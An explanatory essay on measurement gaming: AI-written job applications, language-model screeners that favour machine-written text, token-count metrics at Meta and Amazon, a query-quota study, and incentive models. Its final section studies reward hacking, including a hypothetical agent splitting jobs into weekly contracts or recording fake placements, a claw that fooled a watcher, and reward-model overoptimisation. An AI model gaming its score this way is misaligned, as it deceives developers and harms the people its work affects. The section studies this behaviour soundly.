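Writers' access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9%. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices, and evaluators became more accurate. Experts probably know enough of their field's English vocabulary to direct the tool well. Unlike most employers, the evaluators knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, so the experiment may understate how much it increases errors in a real market.

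For ordinary graduate jobs, a polished letter may not matter much. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 Dutch university students each write an application letter to one of four large companies, and gave some of them ChatGPT. The companies' recruiters, who didn't know about the experiment, rated the letters written with ChatGPT higher, especially those by weaker applicants. But they were no more likely to want to interview the students who had used it. ChatGPT had improved the standard parts of the letters, while the recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity. The students used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and a current model could well describe an applicant's motivation more convincingly.

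In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at guessing which letters had been written with ChatGPT's help. When the researchers told them which ones had, they rated the best letters written without it more highly. An employer might therefore want to reward applicants who write their own letters, but it would have to rely on applicants to say whether they had.

### Screening models that prefer machine-written text

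Employers also use language models to read applications, and those models don't evaluate all writing the same way. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its contents. Each model then chose between its own summary and the person's.

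The larger models chose their own summaries far more often than those written by people. After adjusting for features such as length, vocabulary and tone, the gap was 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, which means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the person's 9%. Models also chose their own summaries in cases where human readers had preferred the person's.

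Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

Much of this apparent self-preference may be a preference for the style that language models share. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference for its own over those of either rival. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, but by only 12 to 15.5 points. When the researchers used human judgements to control for quality, none of the preferences between models was statistically significant. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also reports a preference for certain models' writing, independent of candidate quality.

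Xu and colleagues tried two corrections. In one, they told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the other, they took a majority vote among the model and two much smaller models that had little or no preference for their own writing. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Screening model | No correction | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
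| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote looks like the better remedy, but replacing the large model's two fellow voters with coin tosses would have achieved much of the same reduction in bias. The coins would agree half the time and decide the vote at random, which would halve the gaps to about 41, 40 and 36 but also halve the model's ability to pick the better candidate. The reported results cover only the fall in bias, so an employer should check that a panel can still pick the stronger of two applicants, for example with Castleman and colleagues' pairs. The employer could also use software to copy the facts from every application into a standard form, so that the screening model never receives anyone's prose.

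### Gaming a known rule

An applicant who knows that a screener favors AI-written text has a reason to use AI. Computer scientists study this kind of response as *strategic classification*, a form of adversarial Goodhart that explicitly models the effort and money applicants would spend to respond. An employer sets a rule, applicants learn it, and each changes what the employer sees if the benefit outweighs the effort and money.

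Suppose a firm interviews everyone who scores at least 60 on a test. An interview is worth 10 units of effort to an applicant, and each extra point takes one unit of coaching. Everyone who would have scored at least 50 without coaching will then get enough of it to pass. The firm can restore its original standard by raising the pass mark to 70, because only people who would have scored at least 60 without coaching will find it worthwhile to reach 70. But an applicant who would have scored exactly 60 now needs 10 units of coaching, as much effort as the interview is worth, to show that they meet the original standard.

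Like the correction for CV padding, the higher pass mark works only if coaching costs everyone the same. Someone who pays half a unit per point can gain 20 points and pass from a starting score of 50, while someone who pays two units per point can gain only five and needs to start at 65. The firm therefore interviews some unqualified people who have cheap coaching and rejects some qualified people who don't. No pass mark helps when the cost is close to zero for everyone, as it is with AI-written letters.

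Some of the effort that a rule provokes is useful. Applicants who prepare for a programming test by learning to program improve, while those who memorise leaked questions only game the test. If an hour of learning adds 1 point to the test score and an hour of memorising adds 3, applicants will memorise. Suppose the firm adds a live exercise on which an hour of learning also adds 1 point and memorising adds nothing. When the test counts for a share *w* of the total, an hour of learning adds *w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 point to the total, and an hour of memorising adds 3*w*. Learning adds more if the test counts for less than a third.

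Changing the weights won't always work. If memorising also added 2 points an hour to the live exercise, it would raise the overall score more than learning would under any weights, and the firm would need a different exercise. A rule encourages improvement only when improving is the easiest way to raise the score. Cover letters probably never met this condition, since practising them doesn't make anyone a better programmer.

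### Does it help to keep the rule secret?

Secrecy reduces gaming, but it can make the remaining gaming more harmful. In the earlier example of CV padding, each certificate added 3 points, *a* certificates took *a*²/2 points' worth of effort, and everyone added three. Suppose there are two kinds of certificate, the effort formula applies to each kind separately, and the firm counts only one kind without revealing which. Each certificate is worth 1.5 points on average, so applicants add one and a half of each kind (in practice, one or two). Scores rise by 4.5 points instead of 9, and applicants waste half as much effort.

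But an applicant with a friend at the firm knows which kind counts. She adds three of that kind, gains 9 points and finishes 4.5 points ahead of an equally good rival. Keeping the rule secret therefore lets padding favor people with connections. When everyone knew the rule, padding raised every score equally and did not change the ranking.

Applicants can often guess a selection rule that employers keep secret. On Freelancer.com, applicants could tell that a tailored proposal would help without employers publishing a formula. Keeping the screening model's name secret may also achieve little if most models score the same machine-written style highly. It seems better to announce which skill a test will cover and keep only the questions secret, so that applicants can study the skill but can't memorise the answers.

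### What employers can use instead

The best-documented change is that employers rely more on applicants' records. After the AI tool's launch on Freelancer.com, the link between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply grew by 22%, according to Cui and colleagues. A record of finished jobs is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have one. Before ChatGPT, about 71% of applicants in Galdin and Silbert's data had never won a job on the platform, and a good letter was one of the few ways they could stand out.

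Employers can also pay for more checks. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators' demand for costlier evidence, such as a background check, rose by about 6–9% when writers could use ChatGPT.

Work samples and structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, have long predicted job performance. A 2022 review of selection research by the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated the average correlation at 0.33 for work samples and 0.42 for structured interviews. Most of that evidence predates AI tools that can complete the task. Applicants can now use AI to do a take-home programming exercise, just as they can use it to write a letter. Employers can watch applicants do the exercise, or allow AI and judge how well they use it, which makes sense if they will use it in the job.

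Live interviews take up staff time, so some firms have AI conduct them. In a 2025 field experiment by the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs had an interview with either a person or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job a month after starting. This is good evidence that AI can conduct a useful interview for such jobs. But the experiment compared two kinds of interviewer, so it doesn't show how much better an interview is than a letter, or how well interviews will work once applicants have AI suggesting their answers.

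Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial contracts, which let an employer judge the work itself. A trial is easy to arrange for a website that takes two days to build, but it is a much bigger commitment for someone who would have to leave a permanent job to take it.

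## Counting AI use in performance reviews

In 2025 and 2026, several technology firms that wanted their staff to use AI more began to count how much each employee used it. Their goal was better or faster work, and their usual proxy was the number of *tokens*, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters long and that a question of one or two sentences is about 30 tokens. An AI agent that works for hours can use many millions.

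Firms counted tokens because they had trouble measuring the benefit of AI. When a team finishes a feature a week early, its manager can't easily tell whether AI sped up the work or the feature was simpler than expected. A token count is available every day for every employee. But tokens are a cost, like petrol for a delivery firm, and a driver can burn more petrol without delivering more parcels. The JTPA placement count was flawed, but it did record a result, that someone had a job.

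### Meta's leaderboard

At first, companies asked staff to show what they had achieved with AI. In July 2025 the head of Amazon's Ring business told staff who wanted a promotion to describe how they had used AI to improve efficiency or customers' experience (Fortune, 2025). Later that year Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, announced that the company would expect "AI-driven impact" from its staff in 2026. Particle.news' *Meta Will Make AI-Driven Impact a Core Performance Metric in 2026* reports that Meta planned to judge people by what they achieved with AI and to leave individual usage figures out of their 2025 reviews. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that the policy was fully active by February 2026. Reviews also mattered more because Meta was moving to two review cycles and two bonus payments a year (Fortune, 2026).

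*A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes Claudeonomics, a ranking of token use that one employee built without being asked. It was named after Anthropic's model Claude and covered more than 85,000 Meta employees. It listed the top 250 users by name, with titles such as "Token Legend". Total use over 30 days passed 60 trillion tokens, or about 700 million per employee. The top user averaged 281 billion, roughly 400 times as many. At $5 per million tokens, that person's use would have cost over $1.4 million, though Meta may have paid less.

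Running up one's token count became known as *tokenmaxxing*. *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* (Pearl, 2026) credits a March column by Kevin Roose in the New York Times with making the word widely known. Some Meta employees left agents working for hours to raise their token counts. *The Pulse* (Gergely) reports that developers at Microsoft, Salesforce and other large companies also deliberately ran up their token use because they treated the usage figures as targets.

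Senior executives encouraged heavy AI use. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. Even if those tokens were well worth the money, a colleague who spends as much won't necessarily become as productive, especially if the goal is to climb a leaderboard.

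Claudeonomics closed two days after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it. It closed because its data had been shared outside the company, according to a message on the dashboard. Meta told Fortune that the employee took it down by choice, not at the company's request. Closing this unofficial dashboard did not end the counting of tokens, because Meta also had an official one for software engineers.

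### Meta drops token counts from reviews

The bills soon gave Meta a reason to reconsider. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a June memo to about 6,000 employees warned of internal AI costs in the billions, after staff had used 73.7 trillion tokens in just over 30 days. Meta planned to track spending in real time and set budgets and limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026). Bosworth also changed his emphasis. In a memo that reports date to either April or June, he told staff that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of it, and that token use alone did not measure impact.

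In September two Meta executives, Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan, sent engineers new guidance on performance reviews. *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, by 龙, summarises it from a report by The Information. Meta would no longer use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate engineers' impact. Managers should instead consider the quality and speed of engineers' work and the difficulty and scope of the problems they take on. AI agents were already helping with 93% of code changes. When AI use is that common, it hardly distinguishes one engineer from another. Strathern made a similar point about the upper-second degree.

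Meta described the change as a clarification. Spokesperson Tracy Clayton told WIRED that the company had always evaluated employees on their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance reviews. Gale's original emphasis on results supports this account. But WIRED also reported that the new guidance removed "usage of AI" as a criterion, which suggests the old guidance included it. The Information reported that Meta's performance system had tracked token use along with hundreds of other measures.

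These accounts can all be true. A firm can record a number, give it little or no weight in ratings, and still have employees who believe it counts, because they can see a dashboard but not how managers reach a rating. Some of the employees who spoke to WIRED were relieved that they no longer had to use AI where it didn't help.

Meta's token use did not necessarily fall as a result. The company was encouraging staff to try Hatch, its own agent, which uses more tokens than ordinary chatbots and coding tools. Trying it was voluntary, but employees expected managers to keep valuing skill with AI. Other firms limited spending. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* reports that Microsoft introduced budgets for its engineers and told them that maximising AI use was not its goal. A cap controls spending, but it also limits people who use the tools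 well.

### Amazon keeps a measure it calls flawed

In May 2026 Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. An internal leaderboard, Kirorank, scored staff on their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI platform for developers. Employees had agents do unnecessary tasks to raise their rankings, and Amazon dropped the leaderboard the same month, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026). Amazon said the leaderboard had been a trial version and never a formal or approved tool.

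The weekly target gives developers less reason to waste tokens than the leaderboard did, because they can meet it with one query and gain nothing from running more, whereas every extra token may help on a leaderboard. But one query a week reveals very little about anyone's work. Amazon has also adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. That measure is closer to the goal, if someone can decide which code is useful.

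In October Amazon published a memo with new guidance for its software engineers. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Terk Terkowitz, an Amazon engineering leader, who called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures and warned that turning them into targets could raise costs. He also told engineers that if current AI tools did not help their work, that was "a finding, not a failing", and they should explain why to their manager. He still thought it appropriate to use the measures carefully when thinking about one's career and the organisation's performance, because they still correlated well with the outputs that matter.

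The correlation between token use and output at Amazon is a weak reason to reward token use. The best teams may both deliver more and be keener to try new tools, in which case pushing other teams to use more tokens won't make them as good. If Amazon measures output by counting code changes, the two counts will also rise together whether or not the code is any good, because an agent that writes code uses tokens and produces changes at the same time.

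Amazon gives managers better advice, which is to ask why people around the 10th percentile of AI use are not using it effectively, and to check whether those around the 90th are delivering correspondingly more. Managers who follow this advice use the count only to decide where to look. But some people will always be in the lowest tenth, and they may run a few pointless queries to avoid the conversation. Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) points out that the memo does not specify whether the figures enter formal reviews or promotion decisions. Engineers who read that a measure is relevant to their careers may well assume that it is used in them.

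### Allegations about layoffs

In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company over its plan to lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. They allege that Meta used token-usage dashboards, records of keystrokes and activity, and rankings partly produced by algorithms to help choose whom to dismiss. All 26 had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave, and they claim the system disproportionately selected people who had taken such leave. Meta replied that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*).

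Nobody has proved the allegation. On 17 July, federal judge William Orrick refused to stop the layoffs while the case continued. According to 凤凰网科技's *遭AI针对？美法官驳回26名Meta员工阻止裁员请求* (2026), he held that losing a job was not the kind of irreparable harm that would justify an emergency order, and left the merits to private arbitration. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that he also thought the case raised "serious questions". IBTimes UK's earlier article *Meta Engineer Burned $500K a Month on AI Tokens* linked low usage to a higher risk of dismissal, but it relied on accounts circulating among employees.

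Any firm that compares total token use will have the problem the employees describe, whatever Meta did. Suppose two engineers each use 10 million tokens per month worked, and one is on parental leave for three months of a six-month review period. Her total is 30 million and her colleague's is 60 million, although they use AI at the same rate. Dividing by months worked would remove this error, but it would not help someone whose disability slows her output, and the monthly average still would not measure the value of either engineer's work.

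### A quota of 200 queries a month

News reports can show that some people game a usage count, but not how many do or how it affects their work. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws on much better evidence, the full text and time of every query that about 5,000 employees sent to their company's AI assistant.

The company, given the pseudonym MedTech Corp, makes medical devices in China. On 1 March 2025 it opened the assistant to everyone outside production. The assistant used DeepSeek's language models and drew on the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes instead of 40 to 60. But by the end of the month, only 14.8% of employees had sent it a query.

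On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all these employees to send at least 200 queries a month. They received a formal warning the first time they missed the quota, and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it repeatedly. The fine equalled one yuan per required query, and even trivial questions counted towards the quota.

The quota brought in many first-time users. The share of employees who had tried the assistant rose to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. The company introduced the quota everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group, but it is hard to think of another reason why 31% of the staff first tried the tool in April. A first query shows only that someone tried it. About two in five employees had still never used it after three months, so many must have either accepted the penalties or escaped them.

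Those who did use the assistant often aimed for the quota. Among monthly totals above zero, 12% were exactly 200 and 95% were no higher than 220. People who used the assistant only when they needed it would have had no reason to stop around 200. Users also made many of their queries late in the month. Each of the last few days accounted for 7–8% of the month's queries, compared with about 3% for each working day in the first half.

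Gong and colleagues had a language model classify every query as clearly related to work, weakly related to work, or personal and off-task. The model's labels agreed well with those of human readers on a sample of 1,000 queries. They also marked a query as repeated if it exactly matched one the same employee had already sent that month. By these definitions, 31% of queries under the quota of 200 were repeated or off-task.

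The true share of wasted queries was probably higher, because the test for repeats would miss employees who changed one word of an old question or asked a sensible question about a product without needing the answer. Some exact repeats were probably honest attempts to get a better reply, but many are unlikely to have been, since repeats clustered near the monthly deadline and became rarer after the company reduced the quota.

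### What happened when the company halved the quota

After three months, branches reported that employees found 200 queries time-consuming and hard to complete. Headquarters lowered the quota to 100 in July without looking at what employees were asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and local personnel departments disagreed about whether the memo was binding. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, eight more by December, and 15 enforced the old quota until the end of the year.

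This confusion gave the researchers a comparison. Suppose that average monthly queries fall from 90 to 66 in branches that switch, and rise from 80 to 85 in branches that don't. Without the change, the first group would presumably have risen by five as well, so the estimated effect is −24 − 5 = −29. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. Gong and colleagues applied it to all the branches and months together with the equation

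*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β × *LowerTarget*ⱼₜ + εᵢⱼₜ.

*Y* is the number of queries that employee *i* in branch *j* sent in month *t*. The term αᵢ accounts for each employee's usual level, λₜ for anything that affected the whole company that month, and ε for everything else. *LowerTarget* is 1 once the branch has switched to the target of 100 and 0 before, so β is the effect of switching.

The table gives the estimated change in monthly queries per employee. It also separates employees who sent 180 to 220 queries in at least one month under the old quota from everyone else.

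| Type of query | All employees | Those who had been near 200 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −59.3 | +1.4 |
| Repeated or off-task | −26.0 | −39.3 | −12.9 |
| Work-related and not repeated | −2.7 | −20.0 | +14.3 |

Overall use fell by 30% of its average level, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. The small drop in work-related queries could easily be due to chance. Queries with the top score for relevance to the employee's job rose by 11.5 a month.

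Some people still aimed only to meet the new quota, and 11% of monthly totals above zero were exactly 100. But a quarter of the totals now exceeded the quota by more than 10%, compared with 5% before. Repeated or off-task queries fell from 31% to 18% of all queries.

Gong and colleagues also had monthly sales data for more than 500 salespeople, whose sales rose by about 7% when their branch switched to the lower quota. At least for this group, the company got better results by requiring less of the behaviour it was trying to encourage.

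### How reliable are these estimates?

The comparison assumes that branches that switched would otherwise have changed in the same way as those that didn't. This is more plausible because an ambiguous memo is a fairly arbitrary reason for branches to differ, and because the two groups showed similar trends before the switch. Their size, staff and earlier AI use also did not predict when they would switch. But with only 42 branches, such tests can miss important differences. Before the switch, the branches that switched averaged 88 queries per employee and the others averaged 67, though this gap is not statistically significant.

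A more worrying possibility is that managers who acted promptly on a vague memo were also better managers in other ways. The method accounts for lasting differences between employees, but not for other improvements in the same branches at the same time. The main results held up when Gong and colleagues tried several alternatives, such as leaving out the month of the switch and allowing each branch its own steady trend. With separate branch trends, however, work-related queries fell by 8.7 a month, and repeated or off-task queries made up only about 73% of the total decline.

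The 90% figure also covers two groups of employees who behaved differently. Among those who had been near 200, work-related queries made up a third of the fall, while everyone else sent more of them. The first group's lost work-related queries may have been padding that was plausible enough for the classifier to miss. Or the higher quota may have made these employees practise with the tool in ways that would have helped them later. The records don't show whether anyone used the answers.

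The sales estimate needs the most caution because these salespeople worked in only eight branches. A method suited to so few branches gives a 95% interval of 1% to 14%. Removing any one branch barely changes the estimate, so it does not depend on a single unusual branch.

An effect of 7% is surprisingly large for the amount of work saved. The salespeople sent about 30 fewer queries a month. Even if each query took five minutes, that would save only two and a half hours, or roughly 1.5% of a working month. Gong and colleagues also compared each person's queries and sales from month to month, and found that each additional repeated or off-task query was associated with 0.025% lower sales. At that rate, 28 fewer of them would correspond to a rise of only 0.7%, a tenth of the estimate. The rest might come from avoiding the rush at the end of the month, if that is also when salespeople close deals,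 from better use of the assistant, or from something unrelated to the quota. A gain near the bottom of the 1–14% range is more plausible than one near the top.

### The economics of a distorted measure

Economists had explained long before why a reward like this can do more harm than good. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, examined how strongly to reward a measure that doesn't respond to effort the way the employer's true goal does. Kerr had described the folly of such rewards, and these models can be used to calculate how strong a reward should be.

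Suppose an employee can put effort *a* into using AI for real work and effort *b* into running up the count. Real work is worth 3*a* to the firm, and running up the count is worth nothing. The count is *a* + 2*b*, because a pointless query takes less effort than a useful one. Effort costs the employee ½(*a*² + *b*²), so each extra unit is harder than the last. The *surplus* is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort. Any bonus only moves money from the firm to the employee, so it cancels out.

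If the firm could observe effort directly, it would ask for no padding and choose *a* to maximise 3*a* − ½*a*². The best choice is *a* = 3, which gives a surplus of 9 − 4.5 = 4.5.

But the firm sees only the measure, and pays a bonus of *w* for each point. The employee then maximises

*w*(*a* + 2*b*) − ½(*a*² + *b*²),

and chooses *a* = *w* and *b* = 2*w*. However large or small the bonus, she puts twice as much effort into padding as into real work. The surplus is

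3*w* − ½(*w*² + 4*w*²) = 3*w* − 2.5*w*².

This is largest when 3 − 5*w* = 0, so the best bonus rate is 0.6. The table shows the results at half and twice that rate.

| Bonus rate | Real work, *a* | Padding, *b* | Measure | Value of work | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.675 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |

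Doubling the best bonus rate doubles both the measure and the amount of real work, but it reduces the surplus to zero, because the value of the work rises in proportion to the bonus while the cost of effort rises with the square of the bonus. A manager who looked only at the dashboard or the useful output would think the higher rate was a great success. The firm would eventually notice the cost, because it would have to pay people enough to make up for the extra effort or lose them.

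Even the best rate achieves only a fifth of the ideal surplus. Baker later expressed this kind of loss as the angle between two arrows, one showing how the two kinds of effort affect value, here (3, 0), and the other showing how they affect the measure, here (1, 2). The angle is about 63 degrees, and the best achievable share of the ideal surplus is the square of its cosine, or 0.2. The firm could achieve all of the surplus if the arrows pointed the same way, and should pay no bonus if they were at right angles.

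The effect of rewarding a measure therefore depends on whether the same actions raise both the measure and the value. Amazon's finding that token use correlates with output does not show this. Even if the two rise and fall together across teams for years, a bonus for token use can still mostly produce padding if padding is the easiest way to use more tokens.

In this example, padding tires the employee but doesn't directly take time from real work. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the problem is worse when padding does take that time. Suppose an employee is content to work ten hours a day for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them between real work and padding. Without a bonus, she spends all ten on whatever her manager asks for. If the firm pays even a tiny bonus on *a* + 2*b*, an hour of padding earns her twice as much as an hour of real work, so she spends all ten hours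 padding. In this case, a fixed salary is better than any bonus on this measure. Few employees would respond so completely, but salespeople who spend the last days of the month inventing queries do have less time for customers.

### Halving the quota in the model and in the company

The model can also include a quota with a fine, which MedTech Corp used instead of a bonus per query. If the employee has to reach a total of *Q*, the least tiring way is *a* = *Q*/5 and *b* = 2*Q*/5, and the surplus is 0.6*Q* − 0.1*Q*². Halving the quota from 6 to 3 raises the surplus from zero to 0.9, the most that any quota on this measure can achieve. So a firm that has set its target too high can gain just by halving it, which is roughly what seems to have happened at the company.

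Work-related queries hardly changed, although the model also predicts that real work will fall by half, from 1.2 to 0.6. A simpler explanation fits better. Suppose an employee has 60 useful questions a month and asks them whatever the quota is. Lowering the quota from 200 to 100 then cuts her pointless questions from 140 to 40 and leaves the useful ones unchanged. The people who had been near 200 cut both kinds of query, but cut the pointless ones more, so their behavior was somewhere between this explanation and the model.

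If the simpler story were true of everyone, the best quota would be zero, at least once people had learned what the assistant could do. Hardly anyone had tried it before the quota, so a demanding target for a month or two, followed by a lower one or none, might have brought in as many new users with less padding. Gong and colleagues could not test this, because the company introduced the quota everywhere at the same time and never removed it. They recommend that firms watch how people respond to a target and then adjust it, much as the US Department of Labor kept revising its measures for JTPA.

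A firm can also improve the measure. Suppose the company stopped counting exact repeats and off-task queries, so that padding added only half a point per unit of effort instead of two. In the model, the best bonus rate would rise from 0.6 to 2.4 and the surplus from 0.9 to 3.6. The researchers' classifier could filter out these queries. But employees who knew about it could ask the assistant to write 200 plausible questions about medical devices, so the company would have to keep checking how easy padding had become.

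## AI systems trained to maximise a score

The employees at MedTech Corp had to think of ways to pad their query counts and find time to do it. When a developer trains an AI system to maximise a score, the system can find such shortcuts by trial and error, without anyone intending it. The models in the hiring and promotion cases only made predictions, so they could misjudge a candidate but couldn't change what the candidate had done. An AI *agent* can take actions, such as sending emails and running programs, that change whatever the score counts.

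Suppose a recruitment firm wants people in lasting, suitable work, but trains an agent to maximise one recruiter's placements. The agent can write to candidates and employers, draft contracts and update the placement records. In most practice runs it finds somebody a three-month job, which counts as one placement. In three runs out of 10,000, without being told to, it happens to split such a job into 12 weekly contracts, which count as 12 placements. If each round of training makes every kind of behaviour more common in proportion to its score, the share of runs with weekly contracts rises from 0.03% to 0.4%, 4%, 34% and 86% over four rounds.

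The firm could respond by counting each person only once, but it can forbid only the tricks that somebody has thought of. Training would then strengthen the next most rewarding behaviour, which might be talking candidates into jobs they will leave within a week, or recording placements that never happened.

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes some early examples. A boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the course. A robot claw hovered in front of a ball, so that a person watching thought it had grasped the ball.

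### Learning a score from people's choices

Unlike the number of job placements, the helpfulness of an answer can't be calculated with a formula, so chatbot developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to give the preferred answer a higher score. If one answer scores *s* points more than another, the usual formula puts the chance that a person prefers it at 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the same conversion that the AMS algorithm used. A one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a three-point lead means 95%.

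The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person has read. Developers use these scores in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, like an employer who takes the top scorer among *n* applicants. In *reinforcement learning*, training changes the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A reward model can also reward things that nobody meant it to reward. OpenAI built one to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Chatbots trained with it mentioned such creatures more often, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train later models, which reinforced the pattern. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered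 creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had.

### How the true score rises and falls

Measuring how far developers can safely push a reward model would require people to judge an enormous number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large reward model, the "gold" scorer. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these choices. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold scorer. This let them observe both M (the proxy's score) and G (the gold score) throughout, which no employer can do.

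The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell, a pattern that Gao and colleagues call *overoptimisation*.

They measured how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average, over the new chatbot's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the new chatbot is to give each answer than the original was. It is zero if nothing has changed. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence.

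For best-of-n selection, the gold score relative to the starting point fitted the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

and for reinforcement learning it fitted

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

A larger α makes the gold score climb faster at first, and a larger β makes the proxy's flaws lower it sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

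For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it grows slowly with the number of answers. The table shows the gold score for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from, *n* | Distance, *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

In this example, choosing from 1,000 answers is slightly worse than choosing from 150, and the developer would have to choose from 24 million to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite. Distances also can't be compared between the two methods, because reinforcement learning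 moves the chatbot much further for the same improvement.

Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than guessing. A larger chatbot improved less, since its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The experiment included only two sizes of chatbot, so this is weak evidence that more capable systems don't exploit a reward model any faster.

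Bell-curve noise alone can't explain the fall, because a higher score would still mean a better answer on average, as in the promotion example. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model might learn to favour length, and optimisation would produce answers far longer than anyone wants. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because their chatbots were too weak to manipulate the scorer, but they warned that the curves might no longer hold for AI systems that could.

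The experiment also leaves out errors in human judgement. The gold scorer defined what counted as good, but real people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good, as the person watching the robot claw did.

### Stopping in time

Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, to discourage the chatbot from drifting far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It only made the chatbot stop changing sooner, much as ending the training early would. They cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

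Either method helps only if the developer stops near the peak, and with real users there is no gold scorer to show where the peak is. A developer can ask people to judge successive versions of the chatbot, but their judgements may come too late. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tests a warning score based on probing a model during training. Among versions that were hacking less than 5% of the time but had a high warning score, the hacking rate later reached 37%. Among versions that were already hacking 15–30% of the time but had a low score, it reached only 25%, so current behaviour alone would have misled a developer about which group would later hack more.

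Gao and colleagues point out that the KL divergence is also an incomplete measure of risk, because a small, targeted change can greatly alter a chatbot's behaviour. Limiting drift may therefore offer little protection against a scorer that makes rare, enormous errors, like the windfalls in the promotion example.

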